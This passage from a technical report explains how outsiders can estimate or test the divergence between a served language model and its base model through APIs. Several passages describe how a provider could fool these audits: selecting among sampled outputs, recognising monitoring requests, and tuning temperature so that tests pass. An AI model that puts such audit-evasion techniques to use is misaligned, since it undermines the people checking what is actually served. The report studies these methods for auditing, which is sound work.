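or zero if the first draw matches. The term 1/k enters the sum only if the first k draws all miss, which has probability (1 − p)^k. The average is therefore the sum of (1 − p)^k/k over all k, which is exactly −log p. If q's API also continues prefixes, the same procedure gives −log q, and the difference is an unbiased estimate of the divergence from text alone.

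This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the number of draws has no limit. A token with probability p takes 1/p draws on average. In the four-token example, matching q's tokens takes an average of 2.6 draws from p. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the average can reach 100,000 draws per position even if tuning changed nothing, because each token comes up with probability p and then takes 1/p draws, which adds one draw to the average. Most positions need only a few draws, and a handful of rare tokens account for nearly all of the total. Stopping after 1,000 draws limits the total, but no token can then contribute more than about 7.5 nats, so the estimate of −log p is too low on average.

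Learning the base model's whole next-token distribution takes even more samples. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven, 2025) reviews known results showing that, for K possible tokens and n draws, the best method has a worst-case average error of about (K − 1)/(2n) nats. Reducing this to 0.01 nats for a vocabulary of 100,000 would take about 5 million draws at each position, and errors of that size at 250 positions could still add up to 2.5 nats. Raw frequencies do worse, because their error is infinite if even one possible token never appears in the sample. The usual remedy is to add a fraction of an observation to every token's count.

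Resampling is more practical when the base model is open and only q's entropy is unknown. By the chain rule, the entropy of a response is the sum of the entropies at each position, so the outsider can resample q after each prefix, estimate the entropy from the sampled tokens, and subtract it from the cross-entropy. If q has M plausible tokens at a position, n draws make the limit at that position too high by about (M − 1)/2n nats. With 20 plausible tokens and 100 draws, the excess is about 0.1 nats per position, or 24 nats over 250 tokens. Using 1,000 draws reduces the total to 2.4 nats but requires 250,000 requests per response. The outsider can make fewer requests by sampling positions at random and scaling up the result, but this adds sampling error.

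### Tests that detect a difference

Most research on text-only APIs addresses the easier question of whether two models differ at all, usually to check whether a company hosting an open model is serving the published weights.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole responses:

1. Draw an average of ten responses to each of 25 prompts from the API, and the same number from the published weights.
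2. For each pair of responses to the same prompt, count the positions at which the two have the same token.
3. Add the average count for pairs within the API's sample to the average for pairs within the reference sample, then subtract twice the average for pairs that take one response from each.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with both samples drawn from the published weights. If the real result is larger than 95% of these, conclude that the models differ.

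The prompts were short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, and the responses were at most 50 tokens long. The test had a median power of 77.4% against compression to lower-precision weights and watermarking, which alters token choices so that the text can be recognized later. This means that it typically detected these changes in about three runs out of four. It was much weaker at detecting a switch to 16-bit numbers. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the fine-tuning data was code and the prompts were from Wikipedia.

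Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta released, at less than $1 per audit.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each prompt to the API only once, which makes the test harder for a provider to recognize. For each of 100 prompts, the outsider collects one response from the API and generates 100 with a local copy of the model. The outsider then uses the local copy to rank each token in a response by how likely it was compared with the alternatives, and scores the response by the average logarithm of these ranks. If the API serves the same model, its response's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 local scores. The percentiles of the API's scores should therefore be spread evenly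 between 0 and 1 across the prompts, and a standard statistical test checks whether they are.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that replaced only a fraction of responses, and averaged the test's power over all fractions from none to all. For 4-bit versions of three models, the rank-based test scored 0.39 to 0.64, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for Model Equality Testing with the same 100 requests. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral. Hidden instructions designed to disable a model's safety training were much easier to detect, scoring 0.86 to 0.90. On one commercial endpoint, Model Equality Testing rejected every time because the API left out the space at the start of each response. Restoring the space reduced the rejection rate to 21%.

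Border Inputs, the method of Chauvin and colleagues mentioned earlier, compares an endpoint's answers with its own earlier answers, so it needs no reference weights. The outsider sends very short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer, a sign that the top tokens are nearly tied. The outsider then samples each of these prompts 50 times to record its usual mix of answers. For each later check, the outsider sends five of the prompts three times each and looks for a change in the mix.

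The theory explains why such small samples are enough. As the temperature approaches zero, a small change in the weights becomes impossible to detect on an ordinary prompt, because the model always picks the same token. On a prompt where tokens are exactly tied for most likely, almost any change breaks the tie, and the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit. In the TinyChange benchmark, the method reached an AUC of 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. Its overall AUC of 0.9 was close to that of log-probability tracking, while the best version of Model Equality Testing at about the same price reached 0.61.

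Chauvin and colleagues found at least one suitable prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They also checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

### What a failed or passed test means

When a test rejects equality at the 5% level, the outsider can conclude that the two systems' output distributions differ on the tested prompts, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if they don't. The cause could be anything that affects q. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of five models fixed and added one of three system messages, the shortest of which was a single space. Model Equality Testing rejected equality in 10 of the 15 cases, and the rank-based test did so in 8. These rejections are correct as evidence that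 q changed, because q includes the hidden prompt, but they are false alarms if the test is meant to detect changed weights.

As with log-probability tracking, we can infer little about the size of the divergence from a detected difference. The statistic in Model Equality Testing depends on the squared differences between the two models' token probabilities at each position. In the four-token example, these add up to 0.126. Now suppose q is the base distribution with 1% of the probability moved from a common token to one with a base probability of e^−30. The squared differences then add up to 0.0002, about 600 times less, but the divergence is 0.24 nats, slightly more than in the example.

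The statistic gives a weak lower limit on the divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, the sum of the squared differences at any one position is at most the divergence. Gao, Liang and Guestrin estimated a distance of 0.03 between one provider's version of Llama-3 8B and the published weights, about the same as between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even if that estimate were exact, the lower limit would be at most 0.03 nats. The limit can never exceed 2 nats, because the squared differences at a position sum to at most 2.

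When a test passes, the outsider can conclude only that this test found no difference with these prompts and this many samples. With N responses, no test can reliably detect a divergence much smaller than 1/N nats, which is 0.004 nats for 250 responses. Larger divergences can also go unnoticed. *AgentProv* introduces a test based on which software tools a model chooses to use. With about 1,000 requests, the test distinguished every pair of different models, but it passed a simulated GPT-5.4 endpoint that sent 60% of its requests to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

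A test can miss some differences no matter how many samples the outsider collects. Suppose q answers AA or BB with equal probability, and p answers AB or BA with equal probability. In both models, each position is equally likely to be A or B, so the statistic in Model Equality Testing is zero on average, even though the models never give the same answer and the divergence between them is infinite.

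The rank-based test has a similar gap. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *DiFR* that both tests check only whether responses are statistically consistent with the reference model, so a provider can still choose among many possible outputs. A provider could draw 1,000 responses from the reference model and return the one with the highest reward. If the reward is independent of the rank score, the percentiles stay evenly spread and the test passes as often as it would for an unchanged model, even though the divergence is about 5.9 nats.

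## What goes wrong when part of the system is hidden or misreported?

Most of the methods so far assume that the outsider has the right base model, sees everything the served model writes, and receives log-probabilities from the distribution that model samples from. Commercial services often violate at least one of these assumptions. Sometimes this makes an estimate impossible. In other cases the outsider gets a plausible estimate that is wrong, usually too low.

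### No base model to compare with

The developers of the most capable models mostly keep all their weights private, including those of the base model. In a September 2026 ranking in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models were closed and the next four were open. Meta built its AI reputation on the open Llama models, but in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights, according to aicentral's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

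Even when a developer publishes weights, they may be only those of the tuned model. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, remarks that many companies now release only tuned weights. For example, the two models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* had already gone through tuning similar to that of a commercial reasoning model. Moonshot AI released a base version of Kimi K2 in July 2025, according to LLM Stats, but a year later its pre-release page for *Kimi K3* listed a single planned download and no separate base model.

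Some developers publish both the base and tuned models. DeepSeek, for example, offers V4-Flash-Base and V4-Pro-Base alongside the tuned versions. Its page lists 1.6 trillion parameters for V4-Pro-Base and 862 billion for V4-Pro, probably because the tuned version stores its weights in a more compact format. If so, comparing the two would measure the effect of compression as well as tuning. The European Open Source AI Index, whose entries include Apertus, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, has separate ratings for the availability of base-model weights and finished-model weights. In December 2026 the OpenEuroLLM consortium released a base model with its earlier checkpoints (GeekRadar, *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record*, 2026). Anyone who tunes that model can measure its divergence from the base model or from any of the released checkpoints.

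An outsider without p might use some other open model, s, in its place. The plain estimate then converges to KL(q‖s), and the divergence from the true base model is

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖s) + average over q's responses of log(s/p)

The outsider can't compute the last term without p. Knowing that s and p are close in KL divergence doesn't help either, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. With ordinary distances, the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. The following example with two tokens, X and Y, breaks that rule:

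| Model | Probability of X | Probability of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Served model, q | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Substitute, s | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Base model, p | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Here KL(q‖s) is 0.51 nats and KL(s‖p) is 0.37, which add up to 0.88, but KL(q‖p) is 2.76. KL(s‖p) is small because the substitute s rarely produces X, the token on which it and the base model p disagree most. KL(q‖p) is much larger because the served model q produces X half the time. The gap between KL(q‖p) and the sum of the other two has no upper limit. If s gives X a probability of 0.001 and p gives it e^−100, the first two divergences add up to 2.9 nats, while KL(q‖p) is 49.

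A stronger guarantee, that s never gives any response more than e^c times the probability that p gives it, would limit the last term in the formula to at most c, so KL(q‖p) would be at most KL(q‖s) + c. But checking this requires access to p, and c would probably be large for long responses.

A substitute that differs from p for reasons unrelated to tuning can also make a lightly tuned model look heavily tuned. Kishino and colleagues found that changing only the random seed of pretraining produces a measurably different model, so even repeating the developer's training recipe wouldn't recover p exactly.

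A substitute made from the tuned model may retain some effects of the tuning. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI’s open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* describes how Jack Morris, a doctoral student, reworked the smaller gpt-oss model to behave like a base model again. If the result, gpt-oss-20b-base, is used as the substitute, any effect of tuning that the reworking failed to undo is present in both q and s, so the comparison misses it. Only someone with OpenAI's original base model could find out how much remains.

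### Hidden reasoning

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and their developers withhold it. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the reasoning tokens are not visible through its API. Anthropic returns at most a summary of Claude's reasoning, and for many models it returns no summary by default. Users can't always avoid the problem by turning reasoning off, because Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that a request to do so on Claude Fable 5.1 produces an error.

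The hidden reasoning is usually most of the output. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted between 25 and 46 reasoning tokens per answer token for four OpenAI models. If the divergence per token were the same in the reasoning and the answer, the answer would contribute only 2% to 4% of the total divergence.

The same answer can follow from many chains of reasoning, so its probability is a sum over all of them:

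q(answer) = Σ over reasoning paths of q(path) × q(answer | path)

The developer can compute the term for any one path, but there are far too many possible paths to add them all up. So nobody can compute the answer's probability exactly, even with the weights.

Suppose there are only two reasoning paths, and the answer is yes or no. Both models say yes 90% of the time after the first path and 30% of the time after the second. The base model, p, takes each path half the time, while the served model, q, takes the first path 90% of the time. The probability of a yes is therefore 0.60 under p and 0.84 under q. The divergence between their answers is 0.136 nats, but the divergence for reasoning and answer together is 0.368 nats.

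By the chain rule, the two figures are related as follows:

KL(reasoning and answer) = KL(answer) + average over answers of KL(reasoning | answer)

Divergence is never negative, so the divergence of the answers alone is at most the combined divergence of the reasoning and answers. A developer can estimate the combined divergence in the usual way and use it as an upper limit for the answers. This limit may be very loose, because tuning can change the wording of the reasoning without changing any answers. An optimization budget for a reasoning model therefore has to specify whether it covers the reasoning.

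The developer can estimate the divergence of the answers more closely by sampling reasoning paths. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, train models with a lower bound on the logarithm of an answer's overall probability. They sample a path and take the logarithm of the answer's probability after it, which is lower on average. For a yes from q in the example, it averages −0.215, while the true value is log 0.84, or −0.174. Averaging the probabilities over several paths before taking the logarithm shrinks the gap, which disappears as the number of paths grows. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, also use several paths to tighten the bound, and train a second distribution over reasoning paths to help.

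These estimates are too low for both models, so their difference could be too high or too low. The developer can still get an upper limit on the divergence by treating the two models differently. For q, the average should include the path that produced the answer. That path tends to favour the answer, so the estimate of log q is too high on average. For p, the average should use only fresh paths, which makes the estimate of log p too low. In the example, the limit is 0.409 nats with one path for each model, which is worse than the joint figure, but about 0.139 nats with 100 paths. Long answers need far more paths because fresh reasoning seldom leads to exactly the same wording.

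An outsider can do less, because even if an API returns log-probabilities for the visible answer, each one depends on hidden reasoning that the outsider can't pass on to p. If the outsider subtracts p's overall log-probability for the answer anyway, the result in the example is 0.222 nats instead of 0.136. The excess is the mutual information between q's reasoning and its answer, which is never negative, so the result is another upper limit. The outsider could avoid sampling paths for p by having it answer without reasoning. One pass would then give log p exactly, but for a different reference distribution.

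A summary can't replace the missing reasoning because the calculation requires p's log-probability for the words the model sampled before its answer, and the words in a summary are different.

### Log-probabilities from a different distribution

An API can report its model's log-probabilities accurately and still mislead the outsider, because other parts of the system affect the output.

A hidden prompt is the least troublesome case. The model computes its log-probabilities with the prompt in its context, so they are correct for the served system. The estimate includes the prompt's effect, as it should under the definition of q, but the outsider can't tell how much of the divergence came from training. A prompt can also differ between products or change without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received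 a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered prompt. Two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a faulty update. A measurement made through a developer API might have missed all three.

Decoding settings are harder to handle because they take effect after the model computes its probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* defines log-probabilities at a temperature of 1, but the server may sample at another temperature. Suppose an API reports the probabilities in the q column of the four-token example but samples at a temperature of 0.5. The tokens then appear with probabilities of about (0.964, 0.034, 0.002, 0.0002), and the true divergence from p is 0.547 nats, while the plain estimate gives 0.426.

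Software faults can have larger effects. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. Some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. If such a bug blocked token A in the example, the served distribution would be (0, 0.75, 0.20, 0.05), which is 0.745 nats from p. The estimate from log-probabilities recorded before the faulty step would be −0.865. The outsider could at least tell from a negative average over many samples that something was wrong, whereas the temperature mismatch gives no such warning.

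Choosing among candidate responses can hide all of the divergence. Suppose the provider draws two responses from the base model each time and returns the better one with its original log-probability. In the four-token example, the true divergence is 0.170 nats, but the estimate is zero because the reported log-probabilities all equal the base model's. Karvonen and colleagues make a related point about systems that record a model's internal values as evidence of what it did. The record can show that the model would compute those values for a given text, but the model may not have generated that text.

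When selection is more elaborate, even the provider may not know log q. *HyPER* (2026) studies a method that develops several reasoning paths at once, branching some and dropping others. Branching and dropping paths changes the distribution of finished responses, and the ratio between the new distribution and the intended one is generally too hard to compute.

Log-probabilities may also leave out some tokens. In the forum thread *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a developer reports that OpenAI's API omits special tokens, such as the one that starts a call to outside software, and rescales the rest to sum to one. This is a user's account, not OpenAI's. If it is right, the rescaling can make the divergence look too large. Suppose q and p are identical and both give 30% to an omitted token. The API then reports every other token's probability as 1/0.7 times its true value,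 and the estimate at that position is 0.357 nats when it should be zero. The outsider can correct this by removing the same token from p and rescaling, but must first find out which tokens are missing.

The blog post *What is reasoning* suggests that some APIs may insert the marker that opens the reasoning, or block that marker when the user has turned reasoning off. An inserted token has a probability of 1 in the served system, whatever log-probability the model gave it.

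### When the reported probabilities are wrong

The temperature and selection examples follow a general rule. Suppose an API draws its tokens from q but reports probabilities from another distribution, r, whether by mistake or on purpose. The plain estimate then converges to the average of log(r/p) over tokens from q. Adding and subtracting log q gives

Σ q × log(r/p) = Σ q × log(q/p) − Σ q × log(q/r) = KL(q‖p) − KL(q‖r)

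The estimate is too low by KL(q‖r), which is never negative, so errors of this kind always understate the divergence. In the temperature example, KL(q‖r) is 0.547 − 0.426 = 0.121 nats. If the API reports the base model's values, r equals p and the estimate is 0.203 − 0.203 = 0. Collecting more samples won't help, because the estimate converges to the wrong number. The same identity holds for whole responses, with r built up from the reported values token by token.

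The rule requires that the reported probabilities for the tokens that can appear sum to no more than one, and that the provider fix them before drawing the token. An API that reported 0.99 for whichever token came up would violate both conditions and could make the divergence look much too large. Omitting the special tokens violates the first condition, because the visible tokens' probabilities sum to one in the report but to less than one in the served model. Batching noise, discussed earlier, violates the second, because the noise in a reported value also affected which token the system drew.

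When both conditions hold, the estimate is a lower bound on the divergence, apart from sampling error. An estimate clearly above an optimization budget is therefore evidence that the provider has exceeded it, but one below the budget does little to show that the provider stayed within it unless the outsider can show that r is close to q.

### Checking reported probabilities against frequencies

An outsider can test the reported probabilities r by sampling the same position repeatedly and counting how often each token appears. Suppose the API reports 0.50 for token A, but the served model produces it 80% of the time. A test that raises an alarm at 20 or more A's in 30 draws would catch this misreporting 97% of the time, and would raise a false alarm on an accurate API only 4.9% of the time.

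Smaller misreporting errors take many more draws to detect. Telling 0.80 from 0.78 with 5% error rates in both directions takes about 4,500 draws. Each draw adds KL(q‖r) nats on average to the log-likelihood ratio of q to r. The misreporting lowers the estimate by the same amount, so an error that hides a large divergence at one position is also easy to detect there.

The outsider doesn't have to choose the number of draws in advance. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a sequential test to catch providers that misreport how many tokens they generated. The auditor updates a running score after each request and flags the provider once the score passes 1/α, where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm. A similar test for probabilities could work like this:

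1. Start with a score of 1, and guess that the true probability of A is 0.80 instead of the reported 0.50.
2. Multiply the score by 0.80/0.50 = 1.6 whenever A appears, and by 0.20/0.50 = 0.4 whenever another token does.
3. Raise the alarm if the score reaches 20, which corresponds to α = 5%.

If the report is accurate, the expected multiplier is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. If the true probability is 0.80, the score reaches 20 after 16 to 18 draws on average.

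The main difficulty is that each result covers only one position. The report for the first token can be accurate while the report for the two-hundredth is wrong, and checking every position in 200 responses of 250 tokens would take 1.5 million requests at 30 draws each. Checking a random selection takes far fewer. In the trained Qwen model discussed earlier, the preferred token differed from the base model's at about 4% of positions. If a provider misreported that share of positions, 75 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The threshold for flagging a misreport has to be stricter with that many checks, or accurate reports would set off about four false alarms. Around 60 draws per position would then be enough to detect an error as large as 0.50 in place of 0.80, or 4,500 requests in total. As with recovering full distributions, checking any position after the first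 also requires an API that can continue a supplied prefix.

Hidden reasoning complicates the comparison because each request may follow a different reasoning path. In the yes-or-no example, an API that reports accurately would give yes a probability of 0.90 on some requests and 0.30 on others, while yes would appear 84% of the time. The outsider should therefore compare the frequency of yes with the average of its reported probabilities over all requests, which is also 0.84.

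Some errors are spread too thinly across a response for this method to be practical. Best-of-10 selection moves a long response by about 1.40 nats, which over 500 tokens is an average of 0.0028 nats per token. If the shift were spread evenly, it would take about 1,600 draws at a single position to reach odds of 100 to 1 against the reported values.

The outsider can get more data without repeated sampling by combining many positions. For example, they could collect every position where the top token has a reported probability near 0.50 and check that the model chose it about half the time. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Karvonen and colleagues demonstrated a similar weakness in tests that score a provider's tokens with a trusted copy of the model and average the log-probabilities. After they adjusted a compressed model's temperature so that its average matched the original's,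 the tests did little better than guessing.

A check can also pass because the provider treats it differently from ordinary use. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* warns that a provider could recognize monitoring requests and keep its answers to them consistent while changing the rest. The paper's own one-letter prompt would be easy to spot, and so would 60 requests for the next token after the same prefix. Prompts from real conversations are less conspicuous, and the pay-per-token audit drew its prompts from a public collection of them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* also argues that special treatment would be risky for a provider, since it could create inconsistencies elsewhere and harm its reputation more than an unannounced update would. That may discourage the practice, but an outsider still can't rule it out. Cryptographic or hardware proof of which model ran would be more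 direct evidence, but *IMMACULATE* (2026) points out that the numerical noise described earlier leaves no exact run to compare against.

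## Which providers still return log-probabilities, and why have others stopped?

The tests in the previous section work only if the API returns log-probabilities. OpenAI has restricted its log-probabilities in stages since 2023, and Google dropped them with its Gemini 3 models. Only the changes that followed the extraction research of early 2024 have a published explanation.

### OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

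OpenAI's older completions endpoint once offered scoring access through two options. The "echo" option returned the user's own text along with the reply, and the other attached a log-probability to every token, including those in the user's text. According to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, OpenAI stopped users from combining the two in 2023 but kept each available separately. The change seems to have taken effect in October. A few base models seem to have kept the combination, which would help with KL(q‖p), but only for models tuned from those base models.

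On 15 December 2023, according to its *Changelog* (2026), OpenAI added log-probabilities for generated tokens and their most likely alternatives to Chat Completions, the endpoint for its chat models. Outsiders could now get log q for each token a chat model generated, but they still couldn't have the chat model score text from a base model, which estimating KL(p‖q) requires.

In early March 2024, OpenAI stopped logit bias from changing the log-probabilities its API returned. The changelog doesn't mention this, so the date comes from users. One user had been giving selected tokens a bias of 100 so that only those tokens would appear in the returned list. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, this user dates the change to 3 March and notes that a bias still affected which token the model chose. A user in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, gives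 4 March and adds that the list could now hold 20 tokens instead of 5. The change blocked the cheapest of the recovery methods described earlier, but the longer list gave ordinary users tighter bounds at each position.

A broader restriction came with reasoning models. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, and according to a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, log-probabilities had been missing from all of its reasoning models since then. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, listed settings in 2025 that reasoning models did not support, including log-probabilities, logit bias, temperature and top_p, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total.

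OpenAI extended the restriction to its main line of models with GPT-5 in August 2025. The developer who started the GPT-5 thread had used log-probabilities to judge how far to trust a model's answers, and had to stop after switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini.

Log-probabilities became partly available again with GPT-5.1, released on 13 November 2025. This model introduced a setting that turns reasoning off, and users found that the API returned log-probabilities with that setting, although OpenAI had not announced this. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, reasoning was also off by default on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so outsiders could measure the configuration that developers got unless they turned reasoning on. With reasoning on, even setting the temperature produced an error, according to *feat(openai/azure): enable temperature when reasoning_effort=none*, henry-fung's proposed code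 change to handle this rule.

Requests for several alternative tokens sometimes failed. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user describes testing four models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, the most the user requested, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when the user requested two or more. All four still returned the log-probability of the generated token, so the plain estimate would have been unaffected. A later post reports that GPT-5.4 had begun returning 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

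Another user in the same thread had previously found that the API rejected any top_p other than 0.98, and suspected that it might now be ignoring users' settings and still applying 0.98. If so, and if the API reports probabilities from before the cut-off, each reported log-probability is too low by up to −log 0.98, or 0.02 nats. Over a 500-token response, the estimate of KL(q‖p) could be too low by as much as 10 nats, which is more than the film-review model's total divergence. The error would be much smaller at positions where one token has nearly all the probability.

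GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, always reasons. According to OpenAI's changelog, it supports neither log-probabilities nor custom values for temperature and top_p. Among OpenAI's cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra can run with reasoning off, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. GPT-6.1 Sol, released only a week after GPT-6 Sol, always reasons.

Developers who use any of these models with reasoning on have to remove log-probabilities, temperature and top_p from their requests. This implies that GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra accept all three with reasoning off. But GPT-6.1 Terra reasons by default, so measuring it with reasoning off would give a different q from the one developers normally get.

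OpenAI plans to shut down several older models that return log-probabilities: GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, and GPT-5.1 on 1 April. It recommends GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6 Sol as replacements, and both can run with reasoning off.

### Google's models and the OpenRouter survey

The evidence on Google comes from a short exchange on its developer forum. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported that neither model returned log-probabilities through Vertex AI or AI Studio, Google's two services for developers, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug or deliberate, and whether the feature would come back. The reply was that the behaviour was "WAI" ("working as intended") and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". It gave no reason and mentioned no plan to restore them.

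The broadest count of support across providers is the 2025 OpenRouter survey from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mentioned in the first section. The researchers sent the letter "x" to all 813 endpoints then listed on OpenRouter and requested one token in reply. They repeated the request with log-probabilities turned on for the 710 endpoints that answered correctly, and 164 of those (23%) returned log-probabilities.

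Fireworks AI and Azure returned 5 log-probabilities per token, xAI returned 8, and the other providers returned 20. The 164 endpoints included all of xAI's available models, several of OpenAI's (including the GPT-4.1 series), and open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families.

The 23% is a share of endpoints, so an open-weight model counts once for every company that hosts it. The share of distinct models or of actual traffic could be higher or lower. Some of the 103 endpoints that didn't answer were only temporarily rate-limited, so the total would also vary from day to day.

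A provider can also keep log-probabilities available but make them more expensive to collect. On 24 September 2025, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. The tracking method described earlier needs only one token. At the prices used in the paper, the requirement would raise the cost of a year of hourly checks from $0.14 to about $1.70, still far less than most text-only alternatives cost.

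### The position in December 2026

In the table below, "implied" means that a provider's documentation suggests an ability without stating it, and "unconfirmed" means that the ability may or may not exist.

| Model | Generated-token values | Top-k | Logit bias | Supplied prefixes | Scoring access | Temperature control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No | No |
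| OpenAI GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, reasoning off | Implied | Implied | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Implied |
| The same three models, reasoning on | No | No | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No | No |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Anthropic's newest Claude models | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Not on at least one later model | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
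| Google Gemini 3.X | No | No | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No | Unconfirmed |
| Google Gemini 4 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| xAI's newest models | Yes in 2025, now unconfirmed | 8 in 2025, now unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Open-weight models on a company's servers | Some hosts in 2025, now unconfirmed | 5 or 20 in 2025, now unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
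| Open-weight models on the outsider's own computers | Yes | Yes, up to the whole vocabulary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even for OpenAI, it is hard to tell which models still accept a logit bias. An OpenAI help page still describes the setting, but only for "supported" Chat Completions models, which it does not list. Microsoft's 2025 documentation listed the setting as unsupported for reasoning models, and OpenAI may have kept that restriction for GPT-6.

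The evidence on scoring access is clearer for GPT-6 Astra, which returns no log-probabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists the old completions endpoint, which once offered the echo option, as unsupported. The entry for Claude relies on the error message quoted in the first section, which a later model returned when given a prefix.

For closed models, restoring log-probabilities would help outsiders detect changes, but they still couldn't compute KL(q‖p) without the private base models.

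Losing log-probabilities matters more for hosted open-weight models whose developers have also published the base model. An outsider can compute the base model's log-probability for each generated token, so only the hosted model's is missing. The outsider could run the published tuned weights instead, but the result would apply to the hosted service only if the company serves those weights unchanged and with the same settings. The hosts in the OpenRouter survey are therefore more useful for measuring divergence than the best-known closed models, although their policies are among the least certain entries in the table.

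### Documented and inferred reasons

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* documents one reason providers restrict log-probabilities: to prevent outsiders from extracting parts of a model. The researchers, some of whom work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, disclosed their methods to the affected companies before publication. They report that OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, to block the extraction or make it more expensive. The paper also cites the 2023 ban on combining echo with log-probabilities as a similar defence, but does not explain what prompted it.

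Extraction doesn't require such a drastic response as removing log-probabilities altogether. The paper describes several alternatives:

- The provider could forbid requests that use both a logit bias and log-probabilities. Extraction is about ten times cheaper with both than with the bias alone.
- It could replace the logit bias with a list of blocked tokens. This would prevent the attack, but developers use the bias for other purposes, such as imitating the effect of fine-tuning.
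- It could limit the number of biased requests for each prompt. To stop people from getting around the limit with several accounts, it would have to pool records of all its users' queries, which creates a privacy risk.
- It could disguise the model's hidden size by adding small random components before the final layer. In one demonstration, a version of GPT-2 with a hidden size of 768 appeared to have a size of 1,024.

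OpenAI's fix in March 2024 kept log-probabilities available and lengthened the list it returned. Extraction therefore explains why OpenAI separated the logit bias from the returned values, but it is a weak explanation for why reasoning models don't return log-probabilities. It might help explain the fixed temperature, because *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* warns that unrestricted temperature settings could also leak information about logits over many queries. OpenAI has not given this as its reason.

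OpenAI's pattern fits better with a desire to keep its models' reasoning secret. The probability of each token in an answer depends on the hidden reasoning before it, so log-probabilities could help an outsider reconstruct that reasoning. As described earlier, Nazir and colleagues used log-probabilities to recover hidden prompts. OpenAI also allows log-probabilities on some models only when reasoning is off, and there is then no hidden reasoning to reveal.

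Secrecy about reasoning doesn't fully explain why providers withhold log-probabilities. According to the GPT-5 forum thread, a non-reasoning chat version of GPT-5 also returned none. Google did not mention reasoning in its forum reply.

Some providers may also have stopped because the feature takes engineering work to maintain. Returning log-probabilities adds little computation, since the model calculates the probabilities anyway, but the provider has to keep the feature running across many models and filter out anything it wants to hide. The server errors on GPT-5.2 and its successors suggest that this takes some effort. A user in the GPT-5 thread speculates that OpenAI had been running a second softmax to hide special tokens and unlikely choices, and eventually gave up on the feature, though only OpenAI could confirm this.

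### Whether withdrawal stops distillation

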